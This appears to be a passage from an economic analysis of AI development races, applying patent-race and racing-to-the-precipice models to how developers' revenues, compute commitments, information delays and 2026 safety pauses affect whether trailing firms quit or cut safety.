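Perfect visibility doesn't make this race safe. The formula for the hazard rate implies a 78% chance of disaster before the firms stop if both go on for 3.5 years, and a 22% chance if they stop after one year. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the race can be very dangerous even when there is an upper limit on how far the firms go.

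### How much delay matters

If news is delayed long enough, both firms can keep racing forever, because stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news travels fast enough, the firms go past τ by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

In some cases even a long delay doesn't rule out stopping. In another of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does (this β has nothing to do with the strength of feedback). Both firms can race for ever in equilibrium only if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

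rα/(λ − α + β)

where r is the interest rate. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, this is 1/15, which means an average delay of more than 15 years. The delays that AI developers face are measured in months. But in this example the disaster is so likely that stopping is attractive even if the rival takes years to respond.

Distrust can do more damage if each firm fears that its rival may never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of four months, if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 7%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If each thinks the chance is 50%, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most about 0.5%.

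When trust is low, faster news can make things worse. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and news takes three years on average, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. If news takes one year, that equilibrium disappears, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When the delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and it is again possible for the firms to stop.

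All these results assume that a firm can't start again after stopping. Real pauses are usually temporary, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that the upper limit no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat of resuming could lead firms to stop earlier or to race longer. The limit also changes if a technology remains dangerous after development ends, because firms already living with a severe risk have less to lose by continuing.

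One proposal for making AI research more visible is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. They could tell rivals within days whether a developer had stopped training a certain kind of model. In the model of *Racing to Ruin*, that would shorten the delay. Evidence that a developer keeps its promises might also build trust.

The effect on competition would depend on what the evaluators reported. If they published the scores of unreleased models, a developer would find out much sooner that it was behind. It might then give up, as in the 1983 model, or speed up if it was close enough to catch the leader. If they reported only whether each developer had stopped, they would help rivals stop together without telling them who was ahead.

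## Whether the stakes push trailing developers to quit

A developer that knows it is behind will still stay in the race if it expects to profit by staying. In the main 1983 model, a small lead drives the follower out only when one firm could expect a profit alone but two firms racing to the end would both expect losses. Whether AI development meets this condition depends partly on the final prize and partly on what developers earn and spend before anyone reaches it.

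### What the developers earn and spend

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which doesn't name its source. The figure hadn't changed in two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

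Anthropic said in May that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI may calculate this figure differently, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. Even so, at least two developers are selling AI on a very large scale.

Neither figure is profit. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which draws on the company's prospectus, gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion and its operating expenses as $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The operating loss was therefore about $8 billion. The net loss was $42 billion, but *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge.

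Whether there is room for only one developer depends on what two could expect to earn over the whole race. An operating loss doesn't settle this, because a developer with no rivals might also lose money for years before its research paid off.

### Income before the finish

In the main 1983 model, a firm earns nothing until it makes the discovery. AI developers sell what they have built so far, which lowers the net cost of staying in the race.

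In the earlier example, the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a year. A firm has no chance of success for six years and a hazard rate of 0.5 a year after that. Now suppose each firm also earns a steady income, net of the costs of serving its customers, for as long as it stays in the race. If one firm leads by a month, the expected profits are as follows.

| Income per year | One firm alone | Leader, if both race to the end | Follower, if both race to the end |
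|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −18 | −22 |
| 2 | 36 | −4 | −8 |
| 4 | 52 | 10 | 6 |

Once income covers about 31% of the cost of research, the follower expects a profit even if the leader never leaves, so it stays.

Anthropic's revenue covered about 36% of its operating expenses in 2025. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some of those expenses went to serving customers and nobody knows the real prize or hazard rate. But revenue is too large relative to costs to leave out of the calculation.

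Income from existing AI models helps keep a follower in the race only if quitting would end that income. Models go out of date quickly, so a developer that stopped training new ones would probably soon lose customers to those that continued. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a dangerous race have more reason to stop, because they keep earning from the technology they already have.

Competition can also reduce the income. Financial Express reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of some models to compete with cheaper alternatives. If each firm in the example could earn 4 a year alone but only 2 against a rival, the follower would again expect to lose 8, and the market would support only one firm. OpenAI's flat revenue might be an early sign of this, but two months of figures from an unnamed source are weak evidence.

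### Money already promised

Anthropic's prospectus lists $518 billion in cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations over the coming years, about 41 times its operating expenses for 2025. Dina reports that the company can't cancel most of them.

Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power make quitting less attractive. If it owes the money whether or not it trains models, the payments shouldn't affect its decision to continue, just as money already spent didn't affect the drug companies' decisions. Anthropic could recover part of the cost by letting other companies use the capacity, so the money isn't entirely sunk. But a rival that knows about the commitments should still expect Anthropic to be hard to drive out.

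The same obligations could force a developer out if its income fell short, because a firm can't carry out a threat to spend money it doesn't have. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is about ten times its 2025 operating loss but less than a sixth of its obligations. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. EconoTimes reports that the company now plans to raise no more than $20 billion in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both lower than in September.

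### A prize that only one developer can win

Present revenue would matter much less if the first developer to build a sufficiently capable system gained an overwhelming advantage. Second place might then be worth almost nothing. Even so, in the 1983 model a very large prize encourages the follower to stay in the race, unless it also raises the cost of competing.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how teams might compete for such a prize. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so a less capable team can win by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

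A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that every team's capability is public and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore leaves the leader alone if

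s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can't set its safety level above its lead divided by the enmity, e, without inviting the second team to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

In this model, a tiny lead has almost the opposite effect from epsilon-preemption. As the lead Δ shrinks towards zero, so does the leader's safety, because the second team remains a threat. Teams pay nothing to take part, so they would save nothing by quitting. They also all choose only once, so no team can see a rival pull ahead and reconsider.

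More information also tends to make the race more dangerous. The next table shows the chance of disaster when the range of capabilities is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

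In the 1983 models, prompt information ends the contest because the follower sees that it should quit. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an AI developer that learns it is far behind may also give up the prize, which lowers the risk, while one that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety.

### A contest that only the strongest team enters

One model of an AI race does come close to epsilon-preemption. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, let two teams choose how much to invest in a winner-takes-all contest. If team i invests x and its rival invests y, its chance of winning is

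p = ax/(b + x + y)

where a is the best chance that its technology could ever give it and b reflects how difficult the research is. The chances needn't add up to 100%, since both teams may fail.

Each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and b is 10 for both teams, while a is 0.80 for A and 0.79 for B. Team A invests 70, which gives it a 70% chance of winning and an expected profit of zero. If B then invested 1, its chance of winning would be slightly less than 1%, so it would expect to lose money. B therefore stays out, even though it is only slightly behind A.

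This depends on A's willingness to spend everything it expects to win. If A instead maximizes profit, it would invest only about 18 when alone, which leaves room for B. In the resulting equilibrium, B invests about 68 and A only about 1. Naudé and Dimitri prove that a second team may enter in this case, although an earlier passage in their paper reverses the comparison. If both teams maximized profit, the same formula implies that each would invest about 19.

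A prize for partial success doesn't keep the weaker team in the race either. In this model, investment affects the chance of winning that prize and the main prize in the same way, so the extra prize acts like an increase in the main one and the stronger team invests more. Stage prizes help a follower only when it can win them separately from the main prize.

Naudé and Dimitri infer that few teams will ever compete seriously for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. But the contest they model happens only once, so it does not predict how a team would react to falling behind.

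### Racing for a prize of negative value

In the models considered so far, a firm that quits is safe from further losses. That may not be true in a race that could end in catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that being first to AGI is enormously valuable but that an unsafe system could harm everyone. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed amount of resources over more firms increases the share that goes into speed, which raises the danger.

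Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was racing, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, that a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. A firm's expected payoff is then 40 − 90 = −50 if it wins and −90 if a rival wins. Because the firm is 40 better off winning, it will spend money to improve its chances. If quitting protected it from the catastrophe, it would quit at once, since its expected payoff is negative even if it wins.

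The example leaves out the firm's own effect on the danger. If joining the race made a catastrophe much more likely, staying out could be better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include this effect in their model and find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as an extension of the one-shot race in *Racing to the Precipice*, with market structure added. Neither model divides the race into stages, so neither can show whether a small lead would make the follower quit midway.

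### When a government can't accept losing

A company that quits a patent race loses only its chance of the prize, but a government may think that a foreign rival's victory would leave it worse off than if nobody had won. In the 1983 example, a follower one month behind would have to spend about 70 for a 48% chance at a prize of 100, so it quits. If the leader's victory also left the follower 50 worse off, winning rather than losing would be worth 150 to the follower. A 48% chance of that is worth about 72, so it would stay.

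The motive to catch up is stronger between countries than between companies in the same country. If the leader is American, the American government has little reason to pay a second American developer to catch up, though it may want one as insurance. The Chinese government has a stronger reason to support a Chinese developer. State money could keep a developer going after private investors had given up on it.

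Similar motives can affect companies directly. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI. Some developers may also stay because they think they would be more careful than their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Someone who believes this has a reason not to quit even when there is no money left to make.

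### Trailing firms outside AI

Doraszelski cites four empirical studies, including Lerner's 1997 study of a technology race among disk drive makers, as evidence that the firm behind sometimes works to catch up instead of quitting. Disk drive makers had products to sell between advances, so they weren't racing for a single prize at the end.

He also gives two examples from the news. In 2000 a small company called Transmeta unveiled a chip that could run Intel-compatible software on very little power. Intel promised to match its power consumption by the first half of 2001 and to take the lead within another year or two. Intel was behind only in power consumption, though, and had far more money than Transmeta.

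The other example is the sequencing of the human genome. Celera Genomics entered that race in 1998, even though the publicly funded Human Genome Project was well ahead. Despite its lead, the project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and sped up considerably in 1999. Celera still finished a draft in 2000, which Doraszelski counts as a victory for the underdog. But the project aimed to put the genome in the public domain, so a patent-race model describes its motives poorly.

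Laboratory evidence suggests that followers may also respond by taking more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and had a higher payoff. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. Participants often chose it even when the maximum personal risk was set at 90%. These results agree with Liu's prediction that followers gamble, but volunteers playing for small sums may treat risk differently from people running a company.

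### Who has quit and who has spent more

Four companies that had trained their own large models gave up or cut back between March 2024 and January 2025. They were all much smaller than the companies that now lead.

- **Inflection** lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to selling AI services to businesses. It had raised $1.3 billion the year before and had just released a model that it claimed came close to GPT-4. It was therefore neither penniless nor hopelessly behind, but its chatbot was free and it had no large business to pay for the next model.
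- **Adept** lost several founders to Amazon in June 2024. It said that continuing to develop its own general models would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money.
- **Character.AI** lost its two founders to Google in August 2024 and said it would make more use of other developers' models. In this case rivals' progress did matter, because it gave the company something to buy instead of build.
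- **01.AI**, a Chinese company, stopped training the very largest models around the start of 2025, and some of its researchers moved to Alibaba. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only big technology companies could afford such models.

Money is the clearest explanation in two of these cases and probably the main one in Inflection's. But it is hard to separate from the leaders' advantage, because investors may refuse to pay for another model when they think a rival has already won. A lead could then drive a follower out even if its managers wanted to continue. Epsilon-preemption predicts that a close second will quit because of a slight gap, and none of the four developers fits that description.

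Several developers with more money stayed in the race or joined it while behind. In 2025, after releasing Llama 4, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its new AI laboratory. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4, and the company built one of the world's largest AI data centres the following year. Mistral, a French developer that trailed the American leaders, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025.

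Chinese developers have also kept going. DeepSeek continued to release models after V3, and EconoTimes reports that MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, at the start of December 2026. MiniMax optimised M4 for Chinese-made chips from Huawei and Alibaba. Releasing a large new model shows that a developer hasn't quit, though not that it is catching up.

After Llama 4, Meta was probably further behind than Inflection was when Inflection gave up, but Meta had an advertising business to pay for another attempt. At least in this small, hand-picked set of cases, access to money is therefore a better explanation than the size of the gap for which developers stayed.

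### When the leader stops

The 1983 result also requires the leader to keep working. In 2026, leading developers stopped or delayed some of their work several times, though no rival had driven them out.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and hides its progress from rivals, but they don't gain ground in research unless it also stops work on the next model.

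Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, said that no safety or security incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

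Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the gaps between developers are short. American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost work means as much lost progress as 12 weeks would have meant then.

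However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the six-week delay. Dozens of engineers have already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following.

A planned pause can reverse the 1983 prediction. In the example with no income, suppose everyone knows that the firm one month ahead will stop for two months during its first year. Its rival will then be a month ahead and reach the point of no return first, so by backward induction the firm that started first should quit. If the pause is possible but not certain, the follower has some chance of becoming the favourite without luck or extra computing power, which gives it a reason to stay.

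Anthropic has also set itself a regular delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic must wait 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rule that applied to every developer would slow them all without changing their order. Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic, so it gives rivals a little time with each new model.

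It is too early to say how rivals will respond. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but that was before the announcement, so it wasn't a response. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay meant the company had lost the race.
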